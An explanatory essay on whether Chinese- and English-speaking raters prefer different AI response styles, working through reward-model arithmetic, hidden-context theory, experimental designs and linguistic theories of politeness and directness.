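# Do Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters prefer different AI responses, and do reward models misrank as a result?

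## From raters' choices to a reward model

A reward model is a language model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use one because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. They train the reward model on a limited number of human comparisons, then use it to score new responses automatically while they tune a chat model toward high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone who judges responses for it, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or a visitor voting on a website. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred.

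Raters' preferences may vary with language and culture. A rater in Chengdu and a rater in Chicago can agree that an answer is correct but disagree about whether it is too blunt. If most of the labels come from Chicago, the reward model may learn the preferences of raters there and apply them to responses meant for people in Chengdu. It would then misrank responses for Chinese raters, giving the higher score to the response that most of them like less. How often this happens depends on how much the two groups' choices differ, which has to be measured, and on how training handles the difference, which is mostly arithmetic.

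### From a ranking to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, remains a standard reference for the method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so nine responses yield 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs. To build the reward model, the team took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

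The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means that raters should split evenly. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters should prefer $a$, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, so only the gaps matter.

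Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. It is small when the preferred response already has a much higher score and large when the rejected one does. Now suppose many raters label the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose $a$. With a score gap $d$, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(d)=p$, or $d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In other words, a well-fitted reward model reproduces the share of raters who chose each response, and it ranks first whichever response got more than half of the labels.

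These formulas include no term for the rater. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the underlying assumption that all annotators are identical and every comparison is an independent draw from one distribution. Some variants give each rater a parameter. One multiplies the score gap by a reliability $\gamma_u$ for rater $u$, so that erratic raters count for less. This helps with carelessness but handles differences in taste poorly, since a minority that consistently prefers the other response would tend to look unreliable.

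Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed 72% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Random choices would produce 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from error and some from differences in taste, but the loss function treats both as noise around one shared score.

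Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models could predict the preferences of people who had not labeled the training data. They split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred, fell from 72.4% for contractors in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The drop is small, but OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers' rankings, so the result is weak evidence that a reward model would carry over from one culture to another.

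### Who counts as Chinese or English

"Chinese" can refer to the language of the prompt or to the rater's first language, nationality or place of residence, and these often don't match. A Malaysian whose first language is Mandarin is not a Chinese national. A graduate student from Wuhan who lives in Toronto and rates English responses is Chinese only by first language and nationality.

"English" is, if anything, the looser label. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, but of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and only 17% American, and none gave Chinese as their nationality. A good part of this well-known set of English preference labels therefore came from people who had probably grown up speaking another language, and whose views on politeness may be closer to those common in the Philippines or Bangladesh than in the United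 States. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 report on their annotators, records nation of origin and nation of residence separately for a similar reason.

Which meaning matters depends on the question. Theories about politeness concern upbringing, so they make predictions about first language and nationality. A reward model receives only text, so unless users describe themselves, the language of the prompt is the only one of the four meanings it can react to. When a paper reports only "Chinese annotators", a reader can't tell whether its result is about people or about text. The least ambiguous case is a native annotator, meaning someone who judges text in their first language and comes from the culture in question.

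### Four dimensions of style

Directness means stating a judgement, refusal or criticism openly, without hinting or softening. Deference is wording that places the user, or some authority, above the speaker. Collectivist framing gives reasons based on family, group or social harmony, while individualist framing appeals to the person's own choice. Politeness is wording, such as thanks, apologies and hedges, that protects face, the public standing that a speaker or listener wants to keep.

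Here is an invented pair. A user sends a budget and asks whether to leave a steady job and open a café.

> **Response A.** No. On these figures you run out of cash in month seven. Keep the job until you have saved a year's rent. After that, it's your life and your call.

> **Response B.** Thank you for sharing such a careful plan; you know this trade far better than I do. The first-year cash figures may deserve one more look. Since your family would share the risk, it might be good to talk it over with your parents.

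Response A is more direct, while Response B is more deferential, collectivist and polite. A rater who picks B might prefer any of these features, think B is kinder to a nervous person, or just like longer answers. We can therefore learn very little about style from one label on this pair, and a proper test has to vary one feature at a time. The features can vary separately. For example, "I'm so sorry, but no" is both polite and direct, and "As you wish, sir, though the money will run out" is deferential without hiding the bad news.

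### A worked example

Take a pair that differs only in directness. Suppose 70% of English raters prefer the direct response and 40% of Chinese raters do, and that Chinese raters supply 10% of the labels. These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic holds for any others. The share of all labels that favours the direct response is

$$0.9\times 0.70 + 0.1\times 0.40 = 0.67,$$

and the fitted score gap is $\ln(0.67/0.33)\approx 0.71$ in favour of directness.

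| | English raters | Chinese raters | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring the direct response | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Score gap that fits this share | +0.85 | −0.41 | +0.71 |
| Accuracy of the pooled model | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Best accuracy with a separate ranking per group | 70% | 60% | 69% |

The pooled model ranks the direct response first for everybody. This is a misranking for Chinese raters, because it agrees with only 40% of their labels and the opposite ranking would agree with 60%. Adding Chinese labels would reverse the pooled ranking only if their share $w$ satisfied $0.7(1-w)+0.4w<0.5$, which means $w>2/3$. In an equal mix, 55% of labels would still favor the direct response, because in this example 70% of English raters' labels favor it while only 60% of Chinese raters' labels favor the other response.

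The last column of the table is worrying because a developer who looks at overall accuracy sees 67% where 69% was possible. Getting the pair wrong for an entire group lowers overall accuracy by only two points, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes between training runs. Training does little to correct the error either, because the average loss per label is about 0.634 for the pooled fit and 0.617 for a fit that treats the groups separately.

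Agreement between raters is a weak way to detect the problem. Two raters agree when both choose the direct response or both reject it. Within the English group that happens $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time, within the Chinese group $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$, and across groups $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6=46\%$. So a Chinese rater agrees with another Chinese rater only six points more often than with an English one, although the two groups have opposite majorities. All three figures are well below the roughly 72% that OpenAI measured, which is the rate expected for a pair on which about 83% of raters choose the same side. Most pairs in an ordinary dataset probably differ in correctness or completeness as well as tone, and raters everywhere tend to prefer correct answers, so a dispute over style would appear in the remaining pairs, where raters are more divided.

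### When pooling does no harm

Two groups of raters can differ in their preferences without the reward model misranking responses for either group. If 70% of English-speaking raters and 55% of Chinese-speaking raters prefer the direct response, ranking it higher matches the majority in both groups. But the gap between the two responses' scores is too large for the Chinese-speaking raters, so tuning pushes the chat model toward directness somewhat more than their labels justify. Low accuracy on Chinese labels also doesn't necessarily show misranking. In this example, the reward model agrees with only 55% of them, but no model could do better on that pair.

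The more important exception is that a reward model takes the prompt as input. The score is $r(x,y)$, not $r(y)$, so the prompt's language gives the model a clear cue. If Chinese raters label Chinese prompts and English raters label English ones, the Bradley-Terry loss allows the model to learn a gap of −0.41 for Chinese text and +0.85 for English text. In principle, pooling the data then does no damage.

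This takes enough Chinese labels from the right people. One isolated contrast needs only about a hundred independent labels to put a true rate of 40% two standard errors below half. But a neural network doesn't learn contrasts in isolation. It probably represents blunt refusals in Chinese and English in overlapping ways, so what it learned from a large English dataset will carry over to Chinese until Chinese labels across many topics correct it. A little Chinese data may not be enough. In InstructGPT's dataset, a classifier identified around 4% of the data as non-English, spread across at least 20 languages including Chinese.

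The language cue is also useless if developers translate English preference pairs into Chinese and keep the labels, because the Chinese text then carries English-speaking raters' choices. And it can't help a student from Wuhan who writes to the chat model in English.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The worked example is a case of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as any information that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's culture can be hidden context, as income is in the paper's example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the assistant to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives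 poorer students of information they depend on, and the model has no access to the income data that would explain why the two groups' preferences differ.

Their main theorem describes what the model learns in such cases. Write $u(a,z)$ for how much a rater with hidden context $z$ values response $a$, and $p(a,b)$ for the share of all comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, averaged over the raters. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of alternatives:

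$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

By the theorem, the learned score of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ exactly when $BC(a)>BC(b)$. This assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. Actual training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so the result is best read as describing the method's tendency.

With two responses, the Borda count matches the majority preference, but with three it can differ. For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer a direct response D to a softened one S, and S to a vague hint H. The other 40% prefer S, then H, then D. D wins 60% of the labels against both S and H, so it averages 60%. S wins only 40% against D but 100% against H, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores S highest, even though most raters prefer D. This result depends on H being in the pool, which in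 practice contains whatever responses the chat model writes while developers collect labels.

When raters compare more than two responses, a minority can win some rankings. In the three-response case, S overtakes D once the second group exceeds a third of the raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a simpler picture, in which tuning follows the majority and ignores the minority, as happens in the two-response example. It also proves that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences.

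The Borda count rewards tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 40% really rank D second and H last. If they label honestly, D averages 80% and wins. If they claim to like D least, its average falls to 60% and S wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a group that cared about a model's behaviour might.

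Two further results limit what anyone can recover from pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot, in general, identify the average utility of a response, because a label doesn't record strength of feeling. A rater who finds B marginally nicer and one who finds A insulting produce the same label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater either, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. In the worked example, a pooled rate of 67% fits a mixture of groups at 70% and 40% just as well as a population in which everyone chooses the direct response 67% of the time. Recording each rater's group along with the label removes this ambiguity and takes almost no extra work.

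Even without such records, researchers can detect that something hidden influenced the raters' choices. In the method named in the 2023 paper's title, the reward model outputs a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and researchers then measure how much of the variation the visible text explains. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone and 53% on the two combined. A similar drop after merging labels from Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters would suggest that the groups apply different standards, but it wouldn't show how those standards differ.

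### Whether the choice of raters changes the tuned model

Theory doesn't settle how much any of this matters once a model has been trained. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper at the AAAI-26 conference. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, neither of which is a Chinese-speaking country. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Americans read the responses in English, and Germans read a machine translation checked by a native speaker.

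Ratings differed between social groups. The odds that men rated a response as more toxic were 18% lower than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher among Black participants than among White ones, and 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which in the detailed results is the figure for sensitivity.)

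The researchers then tuned seven open models on separate groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss directly to the chat model instead of training a separate reward model. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black raters'. In each case, the model tuned on the stricter group's ratings did better on the quality that group had rated strictly. An LLM judge, a language model that stands in for human raters, assigned these scores. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

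The choice of raters changes the tuned model, but the changes are small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose they were. Replacing the full set of ratings with a majority vote for each response shrank the reduction to 0.158. This matters for pooling ratings because a majority vote discards minority labels before training starts.

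The regression tables in the study's extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), show no significant difference between German and American participants on any of the five scales. The difference in helpfulness ratings comes closest to significance, at p = 0.07. The survey's language changed along with the country, so one coefficient combines both effects, which could offset each other. Germany is also, by most accounts, culturally closer to the United States than China is. Still, participants' ratings of the same responses differed more clearly by gender, politics and ethnicity than by nationality. And since participants rated responses one at a time for harm and empathy, the study doesn't test whether anyone would choose a direct response over an indirect one.

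### The crossed design

The missing experiment would use a set of preference pairs, each varying one style dimension, with every pair written in both Chinese and English. Both groups of raters would judge all the pairs in both languages. The percentages below, which are invented, split the worked example's 30-point gap into two parts.

| Cell | Prefer the direct response | What the cell isolates |
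|---|---|---|
| English raters, English text | 70% | English raters' taste in everyday use; the baseline |
| Chinese raters, English text | 50% | Against the baseline: the effect of the rater, with the text held fixed |
| English raters, Chinese text | 60% | Against the baseline: the effect of the language, with the raters held fixed |
| Chinese raters, Chinese text | 40% | Chinese raters' taste in everyday use; against the baseline, both effects at once |

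With these numbers, 20 points of the gap come from the raters and 10 from the language. A reward model can learn a language effect from the prompt, but it can't detect a rater effect among people who all write in English. The two effects might also not simply add up. For instance, Chinese raters might turn blunt when reading English while English raters didn't change at all. Detecting that would require all four cells.

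Most existing data, including votes on public comparison sites such as Arena, fills only the two everyday cells. So does the survey in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), in which native speakers of fourteen languages chose between pairs of morals for the same five stories, each in their own language. The study passed every moral through an additional language before translating it into the language of the survey, so that no moral had the advantage of having been written in the reader's own language. A crossed study needs a similar precaution, or raters may pick whichever response sounds less translated.

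The language of the text may affect judgments even when the judge stays the same. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) gave LLM judges the same pairs in English and in Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku changed their verdict on about 14% of pairs, and DeepSeek and Gemini on about 11%. The paper attributes this to instability rather than a general preference for English, and LLM judges are at best a proxy for people. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) had two human annotators per country score stories. The two Chinese annotators' scores correlated at 0.9 for stories in Chinese and at between 0.6 and 0.9 for stories in English. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but the pattern suggests that reading in English adds noise, which a careless analyst could mistake for a difference in taste.

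Recruiting raters is the hard part, because the two mixed cells need bilinguals. Chinese people who read English comfortably are younger, more educated and more exposed to Western media than the average Chinese user. English speakers who read Chinese well are even rarer and no more typical of English-speaking users. The best remedy is probably to have the same bilinguals also label pairs in the everyday cells, alongside people who speak only one of the languages, so that the effect of being bilingual can be measured. Detecting a 10-point difference between two cells takes around 400 independent labels in each, and more if each rater labels many pairs.

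Each pair also needs several raters per cell. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which studied what happens when one pool of annotators replaces another, used two annotators per pool. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would have decided the "majority" on about half of the items. The pools differed substantially on individual items but still ranked six chat models in the same order, so matching leaderboards are weak evidence of shared preferences. The paper also explains why two well-known human feedback datasets cannot substitute for the experiment. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 provides only aggregated scores, with no record of who gave them.

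No published study appears to have collected Chinese and English raters' judgments of chat responses for all four cells. If one did, researchers could test a reward model on the data in an afternoon by scoring every pair in both languages and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response that most raters in a cell rejected. They would compare the model's accuracy in each cell with the highest accuracy that the raters' disagreement allows, which in the worked example is 70% for the English group and 60% for the Chinese group.

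## What linguistics and cultural psychology predict

People who expect Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters to disagree about style usually argue from theories of human conversation. The four theories that come up most often all predate chat models, and they differ on which features of a reply should divide the two groups.

### Four theories of conversation

In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished high-context from low-context communication. In a high-context exchange, most of the meaning comes from the setting and what the two people already know about each other, so their words can be few and indirect. In a low-context exchange, nearly all the meaning is in the words. Hall placed China toward the high end of this scale and the United States toward the low end. His theory therefore predicts that Chinese readers will be content with a conclusion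 that is only hinted at, while American readers will want it spelled out.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987, first published in 1978), start from face. Positive face is the wish for approval and negative face is the wish to be left free of impositions. Criticism threatens the first and requests threaten the second. Before performing an act $x$, a speaker $S$ estimates how much it threatens the hearer $H$:

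$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between speaker and hearer, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act. As $W_x$ grows, the speaker moves from plain statement to friendly softening, then to hedges and apologies, then to hints, and finally to silence. Brown and Levinson claimed that this mechanism is universal and that cultures differ in the values they put into it. If criticism has a higher $R_x$ in China, Chinese speakers should soften it more. But the formula doesn't imply that it is higher, so researchers have to measure it.

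The linguist Gu Yueguo replied in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) that Chinese politeness follows social norms which Brown and Levinson's account misses. The best known is the self-denigration maxim, which tells speakers to lower themselves and raise the other person. Gu's other maxims in that article cover forms of address, tact and generosity. (*Is Self-Denigration Polite or Impolite in Modern Chinese Interpersonal Interaction?* credits Gu with seven maxims, probably because it includes some from a later article in Chinese.)

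Gu's theory clearly predicts more deference, but it predicts less about directness than one might expect. *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) repeats an example, credited to Gu, in which a Mandarin speaker tells a guest to come and eat or the speaker will get angry. An American might find this rude because it pressures the guest, but it is generous by Gu's norms.

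Zhou and Zhang (2018), in *Reconstructing the Politeness Principle in Chinese*, object that Gu never gave a general definition of politeness, formulated some maxims poorly and relied too much on a framework made for English. They define politeness as appropriate behaviour and propose maxims of modesty, respectfulness, friendliness and refinement. Their version keeps the prediction about deference but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because people first have to agree on what behaviour is appropriate for one.

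The fourth theory, from psychology, is Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama's distinction in *Culture and the Self* (1991) between an independent self, which people define by their own traits and wishes, and an interdependent self, which they define by their relationships. Of the four theories, only this one directly predicts collectivist framing. A person with an interdependent self should find "talk it over with your parents" a natural reason to wait, while someone with an independent self may find it irrelevant. However, much of the article's evidence came from Japan, and researchers often extend it to China by analogy.

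Applied to an assistant's reply, the theories predict roughly the following for Chinese-speaking readers, relative to English-speaking ones.

| Theory | Directness | Deference | Collectivist framing | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Like it less | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Need fewer explicit markers |
| Brown and Levinson | Like it less if criticism weighs more in China | Like it more if the user outranks the assistant | No clear prediction | Same mechanism, different amounts |
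| Gu | Like it less in criticism, but accept blunt generosity | Like it more | No clear prediction | Expect modesty and respectful address |
| Markus and Kitayama | Like it less where it strains a relationship | Like it more toward seniors | Like it more | Expect attention to the listener's feelings |

### What readers find polite

Li and colleagues compared 5,300 Twitter posts from the United States with 5,300 posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Two native speakers rated each post from −3 (most impolite) to +3 (most polite). The researchers counted words from 26 politeness categories they had devised and from the categories of two existing word lists, one psychological and one for emotions, and calculated how strongly each category correlated with the ratings. Raters judged only posts in their own language, so the study covers two of the four combinations of rater language and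 post language. They also rated politeness rather than choosing between alternatives.

Several results fit the theories. On Weibo, the honorific "you", *nín*, was associated with higher politeness ratings and the ordinary "you", *nǐ*, with lower ones. On both sites, words about group membership were associated with politeness and informal language with impoliteness, and both associations were stronger on Weibo. However, words of urgency such as "immediately" sounded more polite in Chinese than in English, partly because people use them to show eagerness, as in a post thanking someone for a file and promising to try it at once.

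Other results are harder to interpret. The correlation between gratitude and politeness was almost three times as large on Weibo, which Li and colleagues connect to the importance of reciprocity in collectivist societies. But a correlation also depends on how common a word is. If a marker is either present or absent and always has the same effect, its correlation with politeness grows roughly with the square root of its frequency while the marker is rare, so it would nearly triple if "thanks" appeared in 9% of posts instead of 1%. Cultural explanations can also fit almost any result. Li and colleagues suggest that most emotion words had weaker correlations with the ratings on Weibo because Chinese people tend to conceal emotion. But fear had a stronger link to impoliteness there, and they suggest that this is because readers punish those who fail to conceal it.

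*Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues, 2023) used a larger and more controlled set, 22,800 snippets from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss changes. There were 5,700 each in English, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, all from articles that exist in all four languages. Three native speakers rated each snippet on a five-point scale from rude to polite. The researchers trained a language model to predict the ratings and calculated how much each kind of word or sentence changed its predictions. They averaged over occurrences so that words didn't score higher just for being common.

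Thanks and apologies sounded polite in all four languages. "Please" did not signal politeness in English, Spanish or Chinese, perhaps because editors use it when they are annoyed. The average Chinese and English snippets were both close to neutral, while the average Japanese snippet was nearer to slightly polite. This difference is a reason not to treat East Asia as one culture and fill gaps in the Chinese evidence with Japanese results.

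The finding most relevant to directness is that yes/no questions made a snippet sound more polite in English but mildly rude in Chinese. In one example, a Chinese editor asks whether it is necessary to add so many pictures. Chinese raters called this slightly rude, although it only hints at a criticism. From Hall's theory, we would expect Chinese readers to welcome such a hint. The raters didn't see a blunt version of the same complaint, which they might have liked even less, but the example shows that an indirect sentence isn't automatically polite in Chinese.

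The two studies also seem to contradict each other about in-group words, which sounded rude in Chinese on Wikipedia, while Li and colleagues associate group affiliation with politeness on Weibo. But the categories don't match well. Li and colleagues' English list has words like "bro" and "mate", while the Chinese examples are forms of "we" that include the listener. "We" may also sound presumptuous from an editor in the middle of a dispute but friendly on Weibo. An assistant's reply isn't much like either setting, so it is unclear which result would apply.

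Raters disagreed a lot within each language. Havaldar and colleagues report an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.186, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure is strict, since it counts "polite" and "slightly polite" as a full disagreement, but a value this low means that one Chinese rater's judgment is a poor predictor of another's.

Evidence also suggests that much of politeness is shared across languages. *TyDiP* (Srinivasan and Choi, 2022) collected politeness ratings of requests in nine languages, including Korean and Vietnamese but not Chinese. A multilingual model trained only on English politeness ratings could tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter with 81% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 50%. This supports Brown and Levinson's universal mechanism, although the most extreme requests are the easiest to classify. In eight of the nine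 languages, the study's bilingual raters agreed more when rating in their native language than in English. The average correlation was 0.46 in the native language and 0.36 in English, which is another sign that reading in a second language makes labels noisier.

Translation can also change how polite a text sounds. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained a separate scoring model for each language on native speakers' ratings, then correlated texts' politeness scores before and after translation. For plain translation into Chinese, the correlation was 0.55. The translated texts' scores also clustered near neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for text by Chinese writers. Some of this clustering may come from the scoring models, because models trained on noisy ratings tend to predict values near the average.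 Their typical error was 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, if a developer translates a blunt reply and a gentle one into Chinese, the translations may differ less in tone than the originals did to an English-speaking rater.

### Softening bad news in Mandarin

*Politeness* makes its most testable prediction about bad news, and *When Do LLMs Say “Some”?*, a preprint, tests it in Mandarin. Participants read short stories in which someone asks how many things went wrong. The answer is embarrassing in the face-threatening stories, as when a friend asks how much of her homemade yogurt has spoiled, but not in the neutral ones, as when a colleague asks how many of a supplier's peaches are rotten. In the first experiment, participants completed the answer with one of seven quantifiers, ranging from "none" to "all", which produced 384 responses per condition. In the second, they judged whether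 a given answer was acceptable, which produced 192 judgments of each type of answer in each condition.

| Story and true amount | Chose the accurate word | Chose "some" | Chose "few", "very few" or "none" | Accepted the accurate answer | Accepted "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, all | 83.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 88.0% | 35.9% |
| Face-threatening, all | 2.1% | 46.9% | 38.5% | 10.9% | 93.2% |
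| Neutral, most | 81.5% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 93.8% | 57.8% |
| Face-threatening, most | 1.8% | 44.5% | 53.6% | 18.8% | 94.3% |

The effect is very large, and participants did more than hint. In the face-threatening stories, between two fifths and just over half of the answers were white lies. When everything has spoiled, for example, "some" is vague but true, while "few" is false. Nobody has shown that the same participants would want an assistant to lie to them in that situation.

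The stories probably exaggerate the effect, because the face-threatening ones include the speaker's motive. The friend in the yogurt story answers "in order not to" embarrass the other person. In the second experiment, a granddaughter who doesn't want her grandmother to feel guilty about washing a coat can still answer that all of it is ruined. A participant may reject this answer because it is unkind or because it contradicts her motive. A fairer test would leave the motive out.

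The study also has no English-speaking group. English speakers soften bad news too, for example by telling a friend that a poem "wasn't terrible". *Different scalar terms are affected by face differently* (Terkourafi, Weissman and Roy, 2020) describes earlier research claiming that threats to face stop listeners from taking "some" to mean "not all". So the pattern is real in Mandarin, but there is no reason yet to call it particularly Chinese.

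The preprint tested three chat models, none of them current, on the same materials. In stories where everything had gone wrong and the truth would hurt, people accepted the accurate answer 11% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 52%, GPT-4o 70% and DeepSeek-R1 77%. Like people, the models accepted the tactful "some" more readily in face-threatening stories than in neutral ones, but they rejected blunt answers much less often. Two of the three models come from a Chinese company, so country of origin doesn't seem to explain the difference. A reward model that was equally accepting of blunt answers would score softened answers in Mandarin too low, at least judging by people's responses to these stories.

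### How far national averages go

Hall's scheme has weak empirical support. One of his illustrations for China was its writing system, which requires a reader to know a great deal before looking up a word, but this is weak evidence of how people phrase a refusal. Peter Cardon, in *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008), reviewed 224 articles on business and technical communication and found that researchers had rarely tested the scheme's claims. Where they had, many claims failed, particularly those about directness, the dimension for which people most often cite Hall.

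The contrast between individualist and collectivist countries has somewhat better support in the case of China. In *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), Daphna Oyserman and colleagues pooled many surveys and found that European Americans were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Chinese participants, however, differed substantially from European Americans in the expected direction. Surveys have since applied related ideas to what people want from AI.

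Researchers run into trouble when they use a country's score to predict an individual's choices. Geert Hofstede's individualism index, which grew out of surveys of IBM employees around 1970, long gave the United States 91 points and China 20, but those scores don't show how much individuals in the two countries overlap. Suppose that liking for directness follows a bell curve in both groups and that the American average is half a standard deviation higher, which psychologists would call a medium-sized difference. A randomly chosen Chinese rater would then like directness more than a randomly chosen American 36% of the time. If 70% of Americans preferred the direct response in some pair, 51% of Chinese raters would too, and a reward model could rank it first for both groups without misranking. For only 40% of Chinese raters to prefer it, as in the earlier worked example, the averages would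 have to be almost 0.8 standard deviations apart.

Country scores also average over differences within China. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that people from rice-growing southern provinces scored as more interdependent than people from the wheat-growing north. Age may matter more than region for style. In questionnaires from four mainland cities, younger people denigrated themselves much less than their elders when complimented, so Gu's best-known maxim applies less to the people most likely to use a chatbot. But *Self-Denigration in 21st Century Chinese* (2020) describes old forms of the practice surviving beside many new ones, especially online. A student in Shenzhen could find a reply with the courtesies of a 1980s business letter quaint, or take it as a joke.

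English speakers also vary. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) notes that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. A reward model trained on American labels might therefore misjudge the tone of English responses for British readers.

### What kind of speaker is an assistant?

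Chinese speakers are often said to be blunt with intimates and formal with strangers. Thanking a parent for passing the salt can sound cold because it treats the parent as an outsider, and a good friend may tell you that you have put on weight. But *China Expands Its Courtesy* (Erbaugh, 2008) describes an older pattern in which people were courteous to those they had a relationship with and largely ignored strangers. A speaker's role can also change their style a great deal within the same culture. *Chinese Politeness* (Chen) gives the example of a government spokesperson, who probably speaks differently at a press conference than when disciplining a child.

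Predictions about an assistant depend on which role users give it. In Brown and Levinson's formula, a user who thinks of the assistant as hotel staff assigns a large social distance ($D$) and a large power difference ($P$), which call for *nín* and careful hedging. A user who thinks of it as an old classmate assigns small values to both and may find the same wording stiff. A user who consults it as a doctor might expect it to be both formal and blunt. A Chinese reply has to use *nín*, use *nǐ* or leave the pronoun out, a choice that English doesn't require.

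Chinese and American users may well assign AI assistants different roles. In *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed about a million social media discussions from 2017 to 2023 about conversational agents, including voice assistants such as Siri and companions such as Xiaoice. Weibo users tended to discuss the agents as a source of enjoyment, while Twitter users tended to discuss them as tools. Weibo users also saw voice-based and physically embodied agents as warmer and more competent. If a Chinese user thinks of the assistant as a companion, the rule about intimates would predict *more* tolerance for bluntness, the opposite of what people usually infer from Hall.

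Collectivism alone is a poor explanation for this difference. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Japanese users cared more than Americans about how well a chatbot functions. That would put Japan and China on opposite sides of the United States, although country-level theories usually group them together. The products people had in mind may explain as much as their values do.

### From speaking to reading

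How Chinese speakers talk to each other does not show what they like to read from a chat model. People soften criticism partly to protect themselves, because an offended colleague can make trouble later, and that reason does not apply to a chat model. Face is also public, and a user who asks a chat model about a failing business plan in private has no audience. Some people may use a chat model because they want the answer that their friends are too polite to give.

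Hall's theory may even predict that readers who are used to decoding hints from people want a machine to be explicit, which is the reverse of what people usually take from it. High-context communication works because both sides share a history. When a manager in Shanghai says that a proposal "needs more study", a subordinate who knows her understands that she has rejected it. A chatbot usually has little or no history with the user, so the user can't tell whether "needs more study" is a polite rejection or a literal suggestion. Experimenters have tested a similar idea with a robot that gave implicit or explicit advice.

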